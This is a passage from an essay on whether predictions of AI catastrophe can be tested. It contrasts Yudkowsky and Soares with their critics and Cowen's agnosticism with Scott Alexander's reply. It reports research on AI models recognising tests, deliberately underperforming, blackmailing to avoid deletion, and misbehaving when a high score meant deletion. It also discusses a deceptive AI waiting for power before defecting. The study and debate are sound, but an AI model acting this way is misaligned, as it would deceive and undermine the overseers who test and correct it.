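Critics answer that a claim and its denial are not always equally easy to refute. Another day without Jesus's return never refutes the prediction that he will return at some unspecified time, but his appearance tomorrow would refute the prediction that he never will. The defenders reply that each such day still counts a little against the believer's prediction if she thought he might return that day. But she can avoid even this by expecting him only in the distant future.

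Yudkowsky and Soares's main claim, by contrast, is falsifiable. It would be false if somebody built a superintelligence with current methods and people were still alive many years later. But nobody can run this test safely, and if the claim is true, nobody would survive to record the result.

The more reasonable complaint is about confidence. A person who is 99% sure that an asteroid will hit the Earth should be able to tell astronomers where to point their telescopes tonight. Likewise, someone whose understanding of intelligence makes them almost certain of disaster should be able to make unusual and correct predictions about next year's AI systems. If they can't, their claim may still be true, but it is hard to see how they could be so sure of it.

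### What people predicted before the evidence came in

Defenders of this speculation answer that they did make predictions that evidence could have counted against. They said AI would become powerful within decades and would act as a general agent, when most people thought this was fantasy. Many critics now accept both predictions and dispute only the final outcome the defenders predict.

One reader of the first post on MIRI's blog, from 2007, listed what it implied an AI could do, including making money, being charismatic and proving the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge has since done with Claude. These claims were bold at the time, but as the reader points out, they could never have been proved false, because if no AI had managed these things by now, one still might later. They also concern what AI can do, while the charge of theology is mostly about what it would want.

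Bostrom's predictions from 2014 are more relevant. He described AIs that recognise tests, behave better during them and deliberately do badly when a high score would cause alarm, years before there were language models to check these predictions on. Claude Opus 4 later blackmailed more often when it said the situation was real. The models that Zhang and colleagues studied misbehaved more in a knowledge test when a high score meant deletion.

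These findings support the idea that an AI's behaviour can depend on what it expects people to do with the result. They don't show that it has alien or murderous goals. People also behave better when someone is watching, and some deliberately do badly on tests they don't want to pass, so anyone who expects AI to have human drives could have made the same predictions.

The pessimists also have failed predictions to explain. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers would make them friendly, and have since claimed that their theories fit the new evidence all along. Other critics say that Yudkowsky's earlier work expected clever algorithms to matter much more than computing power. A defender replied that better algorithms account for about half of the progress in AI. Yudkowsky's old forecast about nanotechnology was wrong.

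One part of the theory can be tested now. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would love ice cream, and they think it is just as hard to predict what a trained AI will want. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing it learns during its life. Training directly adjusts every connection in an AI's network, so they think training is more like a human upbringing. A child will almost certainly grow up to think it is wrong to lend money at interest if everyone around them thinks so.

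Defenders answer that fine control doesn't help if the training examples fit several different goals. Experiments support each side on different points. Developers have trained the blackmail out of recent models, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. But in the experiment with the trading ships, replacing 2% of the practice examples reversed most of a model's choices, which suggests the link between training and goals can be fragile. Researchers are settling this dispute by experiment, which theologians can't do with theirs.

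### One critical try

Barnett and colleagues also object to the sharp line that Yudkowsky and Soares draw between the time before an AI could kill everyone and the time after. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their ideas only before that point, but the ideas must work on the first try after it. Barnett and colleagues reply that power comes in degrees. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, when people can still notice and fix problems, as they did with cars and planes.

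Yudkowsky and Soares have compared AI to dragons that will roast their owners once grown, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues remark that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them easier to tame.

A slow rise in power would allow more tests, and more varied ones. If a system could get away with stealing money and doesn't, that is evidence a weaker system couldn't provide. But there will still be a first system that could defeat everyone, and its developers may not know that they have built it. A deceptive system that was willing to wait until it had that much power would also pass every earlier test. The value of those tests therefore depends on how many systems would be that patient, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

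### What follows from not knowing

Some people conclude that if the evidence can't settle how a superintelligence would behave, nobody should try to predict it. In 1998 Bostrom pointed out that complete unpredictability would leave us no reason to be careful or to hurry. Suppose a donor can pay for safety research, faster computers or theatre tickets. If she can foresee nothing about the world after superintelligence, she has no reason to think any of these would make that world better or worse. She should choose by their effects before then, and could reasonably buy the theatre tickets.

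In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) recommends "radical agnosticism". He argues that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would lead to, and that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI, so every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He also argues that people tend to become more pessimistic the longer they think about the future, because it is much easier to describe destruction than to describe how a complicated world would work. He concludes that "we should take the plunge" with AI.

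Scott Alexander replied on his blog Astral Codex Ten in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He asks the reader to imagine that astronomers have seen an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would have any idea what was going to happen, but that would be no reason to relax.

Alexander considers three ways of filling the gap in Cowen's argument and finds that none works. The first is that new inventions have a good record, since none of the hundred or so major ones has killed everyone. But one could also say that more intelligent species have repeatedly replaced their ancestors, which suggests a risk near 100%, so someone has to argue for one comparison over the other. The second is that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible outcomes. But the aliens in his example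 might also be scientists, missionaries or traders, and listing more possibilities doesn't make their ship any safer. The third is that nobody should worry about a danger without proof. Alexander recalls that early in 2020 some doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, when nobody had yet studied whether it did.

These replies are effective against the step from "unknown" to "safe", but Alexander's own rule, that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, has a similar problem. Take three statements about superintelligence: that it will kill everyone, that it will create a paradise, and that life will go on much as before. At most one can be true, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, but under the rule they add up to 150%. To avoid this, a person has to decide which possibilities to treat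 as equally likely, and she can't do that from ignorance alone. Alexander reached his estimate of 33% for extinction by thinking about the arguments.

Cowen is also less agnostic than his phrase suggests. He expects the good effects of AI to considerably outweigh the bad, thinks it may help with other threats to humanity, and has funded some AI safety research. A reader commenting on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* adds that doubts about the distant future don't refute technical warnings about the near future. Engineers can tell that a reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to society.

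Cowen has a better argument that doesn't depend on agnosticism. He says the calm period most Americans have lived through is ending anyway, so refusing AI would not preserve it. If that is right, a halt would also have unknown consequences, and "nobody can predict this, so we must stop" has the same gap in reasoning as "nobody can predict this, so we should go ahead". One argument for waiting is that people can build a superintelligence later but can't undo an extinction. That is a good reason if people would learn something useful in the meantime and nobody else would build one first, but both of these are predictions.

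S.K. imagines a 20% chance that a superintelligence would commit genocide and an 80% chance that it would create a utopia, and concludes that nobody should build one until the chance of genocide is negligible. Most people would probably agree. But the scenario is alarming because of the 20% figure, and anyone who proposes that figure has to justify it with evidence or argument. Someone who puts the risk at one in a billion has to justify that number too.
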